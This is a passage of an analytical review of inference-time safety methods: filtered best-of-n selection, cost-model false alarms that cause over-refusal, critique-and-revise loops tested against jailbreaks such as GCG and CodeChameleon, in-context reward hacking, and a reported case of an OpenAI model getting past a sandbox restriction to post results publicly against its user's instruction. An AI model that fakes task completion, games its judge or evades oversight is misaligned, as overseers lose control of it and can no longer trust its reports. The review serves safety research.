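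In mathematics, "almost surely safe" means safe with probability 1. In Ji and colleagues' proof, any answer that exceeds its budget has an infinite loss. Even a tiny chance of such an answer would make the average loss infinite, so if the best possible way of choosing tokens has a finite average loss, its probability of producing one is zero.

The theorem assumes that staying within budget is possible, and it applies to the best policy, which a limited search may not find. The working system also replaces the infinite loss with a large finite penalty. The theory requires costs that are never negative, so that an answer can't regain budget it has used. InferenceGuard's average costs are all below zero, so the cost model in the experiments doesn't meet this condition.

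A more serious limit is that "safe" here means only that the learned cost stays within 10. If the cost model gives working malware a low cost, InferenceGuard could return it every time and the theorem would still hold.

Ji and colleagues compared several ways of selecting answers to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They generated the answers with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which had been trained with Safe RLHF. In the table, "weighted" means a weighted sum with $w = 5$, and "budget" means the hard limit of 10.

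| Generator and method | Average reward | Answers within budget | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, single answer | 6.15 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best-of-500, weighted | 6.04 | 52.2% | 145 |
| Alpaca, best-of-500, budget | 7.78 | 65.7% | 145 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | 91.0% | 71 |
| Beaver, single answer | 5.83 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Beaver, best-of-200, weighted | 6.61 | 85.8% | 58 |
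| Beaver, best-of-200, budget | 9.01 | 97.8% | 58 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard with critic | 10.27 | 100% | 39 |

InferenceGuard kept the most answers within budget on both generators. On Alpaca, it took about half as long as best-of-500 but somewhat longer than best-of-200 (58 seconds), and it was 65 times slower than a single answer. On Beaver, it was faster than best-of-200 but about 33 times slower than a single answer. Plain best-of-200 and a hard budget came within about two percentage points of InferenceGuard on Beaver, so the critic and the step-by-step search matter most when the generator is unsafe to begin with.

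The Alpaca results also show that choosing a system by average cost alone can mislead an operator. Best-of-500 had a lower average cost with the weighted sum (−1.27) than with the budget (0.42), but fewer of the weighted-sum answers stayed within budget. The comparison is somewhat unfair to weighted sums, because Ji and colleagues used a fixed weight instead of fitting it as LARA does. Still, doubling the weight to 10 on Alpaca raised the share within budget only from 52.2% to 54.0%, and lowered the reward to 5.51.

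The percentages are not true safety rates because the same cost model guided the search and measured the result. Any harmful answer it scored as safe during the search also counted as safe in the evaluation. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

A high safety figure can also come from useless answers. When Ji and colleagues used a method called ARGS to steer Beaver token by token with the cost model, 98.4% of the answers stayed within budget, but the average reward fell to 0.01. The sample answers from this setting are garbled sentence fragments.

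### A penalty that starts at a threshold

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, combine a weight with a threshold. Their best-of-n rule scores each candidate as

$$r - w\max(0,\, c-d)$$

so an answer pays no penalty until its cost exceeds $d$. If $d$ is 0.5 in the three-candidate example, B beats A once $w$ passes 0.86, and B keeps winning however high the weight goes. A strict weight therefore doesn't lead to a refusal as long as a useful answer stays below the threshold. A strict threshold still can. If $d$ is 0.2, B pays a small penalty and the refusal wins at weights above 19.

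Pandit and colleagues prove that if at least one candidate has a cost of $d$ or less, the winner's cost is at most $d+\varepsilon$, provided that the weight $w$ is at least $R/\varepsilon$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. The proof works only if rewards can't be negative. If they range from $-R$ to $R$, $w$ has to be twice as large.

The same argument gives the same bound for a weighted sum with a fixed weight, $r - wc$, although they claim that such a sum can't offer this kind of guarantee. The real advantage of their rule is that it doesn't change the ranking of low-cost answers, whereas a weighted sum with such a large weight would often pick the refusal. Neither rule abstains when every candidate is over the threshold, so an operator has to add that step.

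To test the rule, Pandit and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 80 prompts from a model they had trained with a similar penalty. A human expert judged 76 of the 80 selected answers safe (95%, with a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 98%) and 73 both safe and helpful. For a model trained with Safe RLHF, the expert judged 49 selected answers safe and 44 both safe and helpful.

This test doesn't show that best-of-10 made either model safer, because it has no single-answer baseline. In another experiment in the same paper, reviewers judged single answers from models trained in the same two ways and found 93.6% safe for Pandit and colleagues' method and 64% for Safe RLHF. With best-of-10, the figures were 95% and 61%. The two experiments used different samples of prompts, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gap between the models probably comes from their training.

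### When the cost model rejects harmless answers

Selection can cause over-refusal even at a moderate setting if the cost model overestimates harm. Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 labelled answers from Safe RLHF's own test set. It flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A classifier they trained on Safe RLHF's data, using safe and unsafe labels instead of comparisons, flagged only 22 of the safe answers and missed 8 of the unsafe ones.

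The paper offers two explanations for the older cost model's false alarms. A model trained on comparisons has to rate one of two answers as more harmful even when both are harmless, which can push that answer's cost above the threshold for unsafe. The model also seems to react to alarming words. When a user asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, the model marked the answer unsafe, though it said only that this takes a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. The model also flagged a refusal, apparently because the refusal called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

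The researchers also ran XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. On their own chatbot's answers, the older cost model was correct for 86 of these prompts and the new classifier was correct for 241.

False alarms of this kind are particularly damaging in a loop because they affect every candidate for a prompt. If a filter wrongly rejects 15% of safe answers at random, it will reject all of four safe candidates only about once in 2,000 requests. If it rejects answers for using a word that any good answer must contain, it will reject all four every time. A weighted sum has the same problem, since the penalty lowers the score of every useful candidate but may not lower the score of a short refusal.

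A stricter cost model doesn't necessarily make the released answers much safer. In another test, both cost models judged the same 1,000 answers from Pandit and colleagues' chatbot, and human experts reviewed the ones that each model passed:

| | Safe RLHF cost model | Pandit and colleagues' classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers passed | 230 | 898 |
| Safe answers passed | 217 | 842 |
| Unsafe answers passed | 13 | 56 |
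| Unsafe share of answers passed | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The older model let through 43 fewer unsafe answers but blocked 625 more safe ones. The researchers were comparing their own classifier with a rival, so an independent replication would be valuable. All the selection experiments with two scores described here used generators of 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial models.

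### Choosing the setting

Whether it is worth blocking 625 safe answers to stop 43 unsafe ones depends on how bad each mistake is. Let $L$ be the number of needless refusals that are as bad as one unsafe answer. The stricter cost model is better only if $L$ is above 625/43, or about 14.5. $L$ should be far higher than that for instructions that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it is probably lower for mildly offensive jokes.

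If the cost model gives a well-calibrated probability $p$ that an answer is unsafe, $L$ also determines the threshold. Releasing the answer has an expected loss of $pL$, and refusing has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the operator should release it when

$$p < \frac{1}{1+L}$$

At $L = 14.5$ this means releasing answers with up to a 6.5% chance of being unsafe, and at $L = 1{,}000$ the limit is 0.1%. In a weighted sum, the weight is likewise the loss from one unsafe answer, measured in units of reward. LARA's costs aren't probabilities, so an operator can interpret its weight this way only after checking the costs against labelled answers.

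The right setting also depends on how common harmful requests are. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 16.7 percentage points more of the requests designated for refusal than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but allowed 3.7 points fewer of the benign ones. If one in ten requests on these topics were harmful, switching from Sol to Astra would cause about two needless refusals for each additional harmful request refused. If one in 1,000 were harmful, it would cause about 220. An operator might accept either ratio for biological weapons, but would need to know which one applies.

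Some metrics already build in a balance between helpfulness and harm. Pandit and colleagues' summary score for XSTest gives 70% of the weight to accuracy on harmless prompts and 30% to accuracy on harmful ones, in order to emphasise over-refusal. An operator who picks a cost model by that score adopts the same priorities, whether or not they suit the product.

The engineers who fit the weight shouldn't choose $L$ on their own. Users who get needless refusals complain or leave, which shows up quickly in a company's usage data. People harmed by an answer may never have used the product, so their losses won't appear in that data. A team that tunes for user satisfaction will therefore tend to set the weight too low, while one accountable only for safety incidents will tend to set it too high. Someone accountable for both kinds of error should set $L$ before the tuning starts, with advice from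 people who know the harm in question.

Different harms need different values of $L$, and so separate limits. Under a single limit on average harm, many harmless cooking answers can offset a dangerous chemistry answer. A business that builds on another company's model may have good reason to change some of the settings. A hospital, for example, can justify a lower $L$ for questions about drug doses than a homework app can. But the harm from weapons capable of mass casualties would fall mostly on people outside the business, so the model's developer should set a minimum $L$ for them that its customers can't lower.

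## Self-critique and revision of answers

Best-of-n and its variants choose among answers the model has already written, while a critique-and-revise loop writes a new answer from an old one. The loop can therefore produce a safe answer on a prompt where independently sampled answers are nearly always unsafe. Researchers have measured both this effect and the opposite one, in which the loop rewrites a refusal into an unsafe answer.

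The full loop works as follows:

1. Draw a draft.
2. Show the draft to a checker. If it passes, return it.
3. Prompt the model to criticise the draft against a stated rule, such as a ban on helping with crime.
4. Prompt the model to rewrite the draft in light of the critique.
5. Go back to step 2. If no draft has passed after a fixed number of rounds, abstain.

The basic version lacks the stop test in step 2, so it revises even good drafts. Some versions also have no rule in step 3 and only prompt for feedback.

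### Revisions as training data

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used critique and revision to train a model, which then gave users single answers. The method started with a model trained only to be helpful and a set of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then receives a fixed prompt to identify what is harmful about its answer, and a second to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The rewritten answer advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk.

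The researchers ran four rounds on each prompt, picking one of 16 written principles at random each time. They trained a new model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. This model was less harmful than a model trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. A further stage of reinforcement learning, in which an AI model judged which of two answers was less harmful, removed that difference.

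Bai and colleagues scored the drafts from each round with reward models trained on human comparisons. The harmlessness score rose with every revision and the helpfulness score fell. The researchers also read the answers and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later ones was less obvious. They warn that high scores are poorly calibrated, so the steady rise may exaggerate what the later rounds achieved. Average scores also don't measure the share of final drafts that were still unsafe.

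Small models wrote less harmful revisions when they critiqued their answers first, but large models did about as well without the critique. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its first drafts. A likely reason is that the revision prompt already listed the kinds of harm to remove.

A bad revision matters more in a live loop, where a user receives it, than in training, where one bad revision among some 730,000 examples hardly affects the trained model. A live loop also adds computation to every request, and its users can write prompts that interfere with the revision step.

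### Tests in which revision made answers safer

In *Break the Breakout*, Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024) ran the loop live as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They collected 619 such prompts and drew 2,623 answers from each of three 7-billion-parameter models. A cost model from the Safe RLHF project scored each draft, and the loop revised only the drafts scored as harmful. In the critique prompt, the researchers told the model that it was a detector of harmful content, and they began its critique with words stating that the response had a problem. Without this, the models sometimes judged a harmful draft acceptable because it did what the user had asked.

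The attack success rate is the share of answers that the cost model rated harmful:

| Maximum number of revisions | Zephyr | Starling | Zephyr, request in JSON | Starling, request in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 74.1% | 79.7% | 74.1% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A single revision cut the share of harmful drafts from 79.7% to 5.3%, which redrawing could not have achieved. If 79.7% of first drafts are harmful, the chance that two independent drafts for the same prompt are both harmful is at least $0.797^2$, or 63.5%. The critique and rewriting instructions must therefore account for most of the reduction.

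The gains from each further revision shrink quickly because the drafts that remain harmful are the difficult ones to fix. Zephyr's first revision fixed 93% of the harmful drafts. After the second, 2.9% of answers were still harmful, compared with the 0.4% that would have remained if it had fixed the same share. Neither Zephyr nor Starling reached zero in ten rounds. Llama-2-chat, which had received more safety training, went from 11.9% harmful answers to none in one round.

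Kim and colleagues found that in most failures the critique was correct but the rewriting had gone wrong. The rewriting prompt contained the user's original request, so the model could still follow an instruction in it such as "start your answer with 'Absolutely!'" They therefore put the request and the draft inside JSON, a format for structured data, so that the model would treat them as material to work on. With this change, Zephyr did about as well after one revision as it had after four without it.

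These rates probably understate the remaining harm because the same cost model controlled the loop and scored the result, as in the InferenceGuard tests. It also scored at most 128 tokens of each answer, and many harmful answers become specific only after that.

Kim and colleagues tested the loop only on attacks, so their experiment also doesn't show how it would affect harmless requests. They prompted the model to begin its rewrite with a refusal, so every false alarm turns a usable answer into a refusal. False alarms were common when Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's cost model. Kim and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.6% on a different dataset, and they hid the user's prompt from the cost model to reduce false alarms.

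Research on moral self-correction, in which a model revises biased or toxic text after a general instruction to do better, has found a similar plateau. According to *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), repeating the instruction activates moral concepts in the model. Over successive rounds these concepts stabilize and the model becomes less uncertain, so further rounds change little. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) argues that the changes from self-correction are superficial, because the instruction helps the model find a shortcut to a more acceptable answer but leaves much of the immoral content in its intermediate activations.

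If the returned text is safe, an operator may not care what remains in the activations. What remains there matters more when someone is trying to cancel the instruction's effect, as with the jailbreak prompts in the rewriting step.

A 2026 test covers more recent models. Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, compared two live loops on 1,000 adversarial prompts. One followed the Constitutional AI procedure for four rounds. The other ran a single round in which the critique prompt quoted articles of the French penal code. Gemini 2.5 Flash had first sorted each prompt into categories such as fraud or violence, so that the loop could quote the relevant articles. GPT-5 judged what share of the answers was harmful:

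| Model | First draft | Four rounds, general principles | One round, legal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Its first drafts were almost as harmful as Gemini's, and revision helped it about as much as it helped Gemini. The legal loop was also faster. With Qwen, it took 48 seconds per prompt, while the four-round loop took 151.

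The legal loop's advantage may come from something other than the law. Its rewriting prompt also banned harmful content in fictional or creative settings, which are often used to get around safety training, and the researchers didn't test that ban separately. The relevance of the principles may matter too. A loop that picks one of 16 principles at random in each of four rounds has only a 23% chance of using any given principle, whereas the legal loop always quoted articles chosen for the type of request. The experiment left out prompts that fitted none of its five categories, and the method has no rule for those prompts.

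Delage and colleagues, three of whom work for the company JustAI, also asked the judges to mark down safe answers that had become useless. In every row of their results, this score and the share of harmful answers add up to exactly 100%, so the score provides no separate information about usefulness. The residual rate also depends on the judge. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with legal articles, it was 3.6% when GPT-5 was the judge and 9.4% when Gemini itself was.

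### Checking the answer while writing it

Progressive Self-Reflection is often grouped with these loops, but it interrupts the answer before there is a complete draft to revise. Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, describe it as follows:

1. Write 32 tokens.
2. Add a sentence that asks whether the text so far is harmless or harmful, and compare the probabilities that the model gives to those two words.
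3. If "harmless" is at least as probable, remove the added sentence and continue.
4. Otherwise, go back to the last checkpoint that passed and continue differently from there, or return a safe fallback.

The model acts as its own checker, with no extra training. The best-known result is a fall in attack success from 77.5% to 5.9% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It comes from one benchmark, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of a harmful answer and the model has to continue from them. Checking partway through suits this attack well, because the harmful text is already visible at the first check. On the same model, the results for other attacks varied widely:

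| Attack | Without checks | With checks throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening supplied | 77.5% | 5.9% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves natural-sounding jailbreaks | 72.9% | 0% |
| GCG, which searches for effective strings of tokens | 73.9% | 15.8% |
| Request disguised as a language game | 88.6% | 46.2% |
| CodeChameleon, a request disguised as encrypted code | 96.4% | 60.5% |

Phan and colleagues point out that the method can catch only what the model recognises as harmful. If harm is disguised well enough that the model misses it when writing an answer, the model is likely to miss it when reviewing that answer too.

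Different checkers miss different attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the CodeChameleon attack still succeeded 31.5% of the time with self-checking, but two small classifiers that read the user's prompt, PromptGuard and PSA Detector, reduced that rate to zero. Against harmful openings, self-checking cut attack success to 7.9%, while it stayed near 35% with either classifier. An operator could use both kinds of check, although the paper gives no false-alarm rates for the classifiers.

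Self-checking had almost no effect on scores for summarising, school maths and exam questions. These tasks rarely contain alarming language, so they don't test whether self-checking makes the model refuse too many borderline requests. Because the checks take time, the researchers trained a small network to predict from the model's internal state how many checks a request needs. With this network, attacks on Llama succeeded 8% of the time on a separate test, compared with 10% with a single fixed check, and the model took less time on harmless summaries.

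### When revision undid refusals

Yang and colleagues found the opposite effect. They used plain harmful requests and told the model only to give feedback on its previous response and update it. Neither this prompt nor the system prompt, which described a helpful assistant, mentioned safety. The loop had no test for when to stop and produced up to 16 drafts.

Revision raised Qwen2.5-3B's attack success rate above that of a single answer on all three sets of requests. The model changed a refusal to a harmful answer almost twice as often as it did the reverse. In one case, it refused to write a Twitter profile for a white nationalist. On revision, it noted that the user was looking for a specific response and wrote the profile. A model told to improve a refusal, with no mention of safety, can easily treat the refusal as the flaw. Other sizes of Qwen2.5 mostly followed the same pattern.

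The researchers also tested debate, in which several copies of a model answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. One of the models then picks the final answer. Debate usually raised attack success, but by less than self-refinement did. The exception was the 14-billion-parameter model, which was safer with debate than with a single answer, mainly because most copies refused in the first round. The 3-billion-parameter model sometimes gave unsafe answers even after every copy had refused. In one case, two copies declined to explain how to hotwire a car, but one of them then praised the earlier response and added instructions.

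Mixing model families lowered attack success over the rounds of debate. In debates between Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the group usually became about as safe as its safest member. Qwen and Llama together became safer than either was alone. When a user asked what tools would cut down a stop sign, Llama listed several and Qwen declined, but Llama also declined after reading Qwen's reply.

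These experiments were small. One set had 37 requests, so a single changed answer moved the rate by 2.7 percentage points, and the other two had 50 each. The generators were small models from 2024, and GPT-4o-mini was the only judge of harm. The direction of the change was fairly consistent across model sizes, but the results don't give a reliable estimate of how much less safe a current product would become.

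### Why the results conflict

Yang and colleagues noticed that their result contradicted that of Kim and colleagues, and suggested the missing safety instruction as one possible reason. The experiments also differ in the test for when to stop revising, the source of the criticism, and how harmful the first drafts were.

The first explanation has indirect support. *Constitutional AI*, *Break the Breakout* and *Statutory AI* all named harm in their prompts, and revision helped in all three. Specific feedback also matters for general answer quality. In *RefineBench* (2025), most models stayed the same or got slightly worse when they revised without guidance, and even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 31.3%. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B gained 1.4 percentage points, while the ordinary version lost 1.6. When feedback stated what to fix, some models went from below 30% to nearly perfect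 within five rounds.

But a general safety instruction isn't always enough. Yang and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B a system prompt that described an ethical instructor and told it to refuse harmful requests if necessary. Its first answers were safer than under a prompt that put the user's wishes first, but attack success still rose with more rounds of self-refinement. The request to update the answer was the same as before. So the safety rule may need to be in the critique and rewriting prompts, as it was in the successful loops. None of these papers compared the two placements on the same model and attacks.

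The stop test matters because it protects good drafts. Suppose that each round of revision makes an unsafe draft safe with probability $s$, and a safe draft unsafe with probability $f$. If the loop revises every draft, the unsafe rate after $i$ rounds is

$$u_i = u^* + (u_0-u^*)(1-f-s)^i, \qquad u^* = \frac{f}{f+s}$$

where $u_0$ is the unsafe rate of first drafts. When $f+s$ is below 1, the rate moves steadily towards $u^*$, from above or from below. With $s$ = 38% and $f$ = 2%, $u^*$ is 5%:

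| Rounds | Unsafe rate, starting at 60% | Unsafe rate, starting at 1% | Starting at 1%, stopping at the first safe draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 38% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 12% | 4.5% | 0.15% |
| 16 | 5% | 5% | 0.0005% |

The same revision prompt makes an unsafe model much safer and a safe model five times less safe. This could explain part of the conflict. In the tests by Kim and colleagues and Delage and colleagues, most first drafts were harmful, except those from Llama-2-chat, so revision had few safe answers to spoil. However, $s$ and $f$ aren't constant in practice, as Zephyr's shrinking gains show, and none of these studies varied the starting rate while keeping everything else the same.

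A loop can improve answers without a stop test, as both loops in *Statutory AI* did. But Kim and colleagues always used a stop test in their loop and Yang and colleagues never did, so the test's separate effect is unknown.

Stopping early also has a drawback if the checker makes mistakes, because an unsafe draft that it wrongly passes is never revised again. In the example, suppose the checker misses 10% of unsafe drafts and never flags a safe one. If 60% of first drafts are unsafe, the loop returns an unsafe answer 13.6% of the time even with unlimited rounds, compared with 5% for the loop that keeps revising. If only 1% are unsafe, the same checker reduces the rate to 0.23%, so early stopping is a clear improvement when most drafts are already safe.

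Of the possible explanations, the difference between critic and author has been tested most directly. In the debates, the attack success rate rose when copies of one model debated each other but fell when the models came from different families. Part of the effect may come from adding a safer model, but that can't explain why Qwen and Llama did better together than either did alone.

The critic may not need different weights from the model it critiques. In a debate between two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one with the ethical system prompt and one with the prompt to please the user, attack success stayed low throughout. When the ethical copy revised its answers alone, it became less safe, so the exchange between the two roles seems to have helped. The result is encouraging for operators who can use only one model, but it comes from one small model and fewer than 150 requests.

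It is also unclear whether unguided revision still undoes refusals in reasoning models. *Statutory AI* tested a reasoning model, but the instructions in both of its loops mentioned harm. *RefineBench* tested unguided revision in several reasoning models, but it measured answer quality, not refusals. An operator who wants to add a generic "improve your answer" step to a current model should assume it could undo refusals until a test on that model shows otherwise.

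### Testing a revision loop before deployment

Measuring $s$ and $f$ separately is most useful, because a single attack success rate combines them. To estimate $s$, an operator can collect unsafe drafts, revise each one once and have people label the results. Estimating $f$ requires the same procedure with safe drafts, especially refusals of harmful requests. A benchmark made up of successful jailbreaks contains few safe drafts, so a loop can score very well on it even if the loop often turns refusals into unsafe answers.

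An operator can also avoid much of the danger by not revising refusals. If a refusal seems unnecessary, a separate checker can decide whether the request was harmless before the loop tries again. For drafts that need revision, the rewriting prompt should name the problem and present the user's request as quoted material. The last revision needs checking like any other draft. The algorithm published by Kim and colleagues omits this step and returns whatever the model wrote in the final round.

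## Loops that revise towards a score

When a judge scores each draft in a critique-and-revise loop and the model rewrites it to score higher, there is a further risk that the drafts will come to fit the judge's mistakes over several rounds. This can happen even though the model's weights never change, because the scores and comments enter its context, the text it reads before writing the next draft.

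### How a model with fixed weights overoptimises

In such a loop, each new draft depends on everything that came before it:

$$d_{i+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid q,\, d_0, f_0, \ldots, d_i, f_i)$$

where $q$ is the request, $d_i$ is a draft, $f_i$ is the judge's feedback on it and $p$ is the model. In best-of-n, each candidate depends on $q$ alone, so no candidate learns from another. As Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out, a small change in the text a model reads can greatly change what it writes.

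Suppose a model that writes job applications invents an achievement in 0.1% of its first drafts. Best-of-16 raises this to at most 1.6%, even if the reward model always scores drafts with invented achievements highest. But if a judge comments that the application needs a more impressive example, the model might invent an achievement in half of its second drafts.

This also affects the failure-rate formulas for redraw loops, which use approval rates measured on independent drafts. If an operator starts telling the generator why the checker rejected a draft, the generator will write the next one to satisfy the checker. The approval rate for unsafe first drafts is then a poor estimate of the rate for unsafe revisions, so the operator has to measure the approval rate again on revisions.

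In-context reward hacking occurs when a judge's scores rise over rounds of revision while the quality they are meant to measure stays flat or falls. It happens without any change to the model's weights.

### The essay-editing experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested for this with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. A second copy, the author, rewrote the essay. The loop ran for five rounds, with GPT-3.5 in both roles or GPT-4 in both.

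The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays on the same criteria. Three of them read each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

GPT-3.5 and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. As the essays were revised, the model's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the model's stayed high. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the others, the human scores levelled off after one round or dropped in the last few. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by a smaller margin, and the human scores for its later drafts were rising again.

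The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores depended on how many previous rounds each GPT-3.5 role was given, which was either one or three. When both roles were given the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the roles were given different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, though with only 23 essays per setting, the test could have missed a moderate gap.

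The conversation itself probably inflated the judge's scores, perhaps because the judge could see that the author had followed its advice. Pan and colleagues suggest instead that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model, so the essays drift towards text that both misjudge. But they also had an "offline" judge score the essays, using the same model and criteria but without access to the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited a blind spot in the model, this judge should have overrated them too.

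A loop can also do harm when its score is accurate. In a separate 2024 experiment led by Alexander Pan, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging. The tweets became more toxic as the loop optimised for engagement, according to simulated readers. A better measure of engagement wouldn't have helped, because the score didn't account for toxicity. An operator whose loop optimises for helpfulness therefore has to measure harm separately in every round.

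### When reflection leads to cheating

The model in the essay loop had no obvious way to cheat. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave four OpenAI models tasks in which only a dishonest shortcut earned a high reward. After a low-reward attempt, each model saw its reward, reflected on how to improve and tried again in the same context.

In one task, the model could succeed only by falsely recording unfinished work as done. GPT-4o-mini did this in none of 10,000 independent attempts, but in 2% of the 512 runs that allowed reflection. For GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, reflection raised the rate from just above zero to as much as 97%.

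More capable models cheated more often and after fewer rounds, whereas the stronger model did better in the essay experiment. These results are compatible because a stronger model in the essay loop was also a stronger judge, but here the reward rule was fixed, so a stronger model was only better at finding the rule's flaw.

The 97% figure doesn't indicate how often a model would cheat in ordinary use, because the models had no honest way to get a high reward. It also comes from a small test, with 32 runs for each of the two o1 models. In the most serious task, where a model could alter the code that calculated its reward, reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to do so.

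### Tests on newer models

All the models in those experiments are now obsolete, and no one appears to have repeated the essay experiment with human readers on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer tests had models revise scientific papers for AI reviewers.

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, used Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor for ten rounds on 984 papers. The reviewer saw only the current version of each paper. The researchers compared the final scores with the original ones under several rules for editing:

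| What the editor could change | Papers with a higher score | Papers with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the reviewer scored the same paper again) | 27% | 28% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 22% |
| No explicit rule on deeper changes | 31% | 25% |
| Anything, including invented evidence | 36% | 28% |

Cosmetic edits raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% got a higher score with no edits at all because the reviewer's scores vary from run to run. The effect of the edits beyond this variation was statistically clear but small. Allowing the model to invent evidence didn't increase the effect, possibly because the model rarely did so or because the new claims contradicted the rest of the paper. No human reviewed the edited papers, so some of the improvement may reflect clearer writing. *LLM-REVal* (2025) has the same ambiguity in its finding that rejected papers gained 0.30 to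 0.36 points from AI reviewers after a single revision.

The system in *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) revised 30 papers over five rounds, and it could run new experiments and change the code as well as the text. The AI reviewer that guided the revisions scored the originals 5.37 on average and the best revision of each paper 6.53, a gain of 1.16 points. A second AI reviewer, whose comments the system never saw, gave averages of 5.50 and 6.15, a gain of 0.65 points.

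Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers really improved. This is plausible, since the system fixed 85% of the weaknesses in experiments and presentation but only 11% of those in the underlying idea, as one would expect from real revision. But both reviewers are models and may share errors. Choosing each paper's highest-scoring revision also favours revisions that scored well by chance, an effect known as the winner's curse.

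Tests on code can measure true quality more directly. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected results of two tests in each, so that no correct program could pass them. In each round, the model saw one test that its program had failed and revised the program. A separate set of correct tests, hidden from the model, measured the program's true quality.

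All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got worse over the rounds. For most of them, the largest drop came in the first revision. GPT-5 often broke a correct program after a wrong test and repaired it after a correct one, so its results went up and down. Claude's results kept falling, although they improved steadily when all the tests were correct.

For most of the models, 40% to 70% of the failures came from what Chen and colleagues call semantic drift, in which the model revises its program until it breaks the original specification or solves a different problem. The models rarely hard-coded the expected answer to a particular test. They relied on a checker that was wrong, rather than trying to exploit a loophole, and a safety checker with a consistent false alarm could mislead a revision loop in the same way.

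### Agents that keep trying

A loop that revises an essay refines an output, but an agent that retries a task can also refine its policy, meaning how it approaches the task. If the software denies the agent access to a file, the refusal acts as feedback, just as a low score would, and the agent may treat it as another problem to solve.

Repeated attempts would increase the risk even if the agent learned nothing between them. An agent with a 0.1% chance of crossing a limit on each attempt has a 63% chance of crossing it at least once in 1,000 attempts. The real risk may be higher, because the agent can learn about the limit from each failure.

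OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internally used model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

In one case, the model's user told it to share its results on a public benchmark only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed those instructions and, after about an hour of trying, got past the restriction and posted the results publicly. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security control that blocked the attempt. OpenAI notes that each step in a long run can look acceptable even when nobody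 would have approved the outcome. A checker that judges one action at a time can miss such an outcome.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes before restoring it:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, after finding that its models got worse at this as runs grew longer.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it and alert the user.
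- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In the several weeks between restoring limited access and publishing the statement, the company saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

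This is useful evidence that a monitor should follow the whole run, but operators can't get a failure rate from it. OpenAI published no counts and didn't separate the effects of the four changes. The replays covered only failures OpenAI already knew about, and the model didn't always repeat them. The monitor also relies on the user, who can let a paused run continue. If it raises too many false alarms, users may start to approve everything, so OpenAI's continuing work to reduce needless interruptions matters for safety.

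### Warning signs

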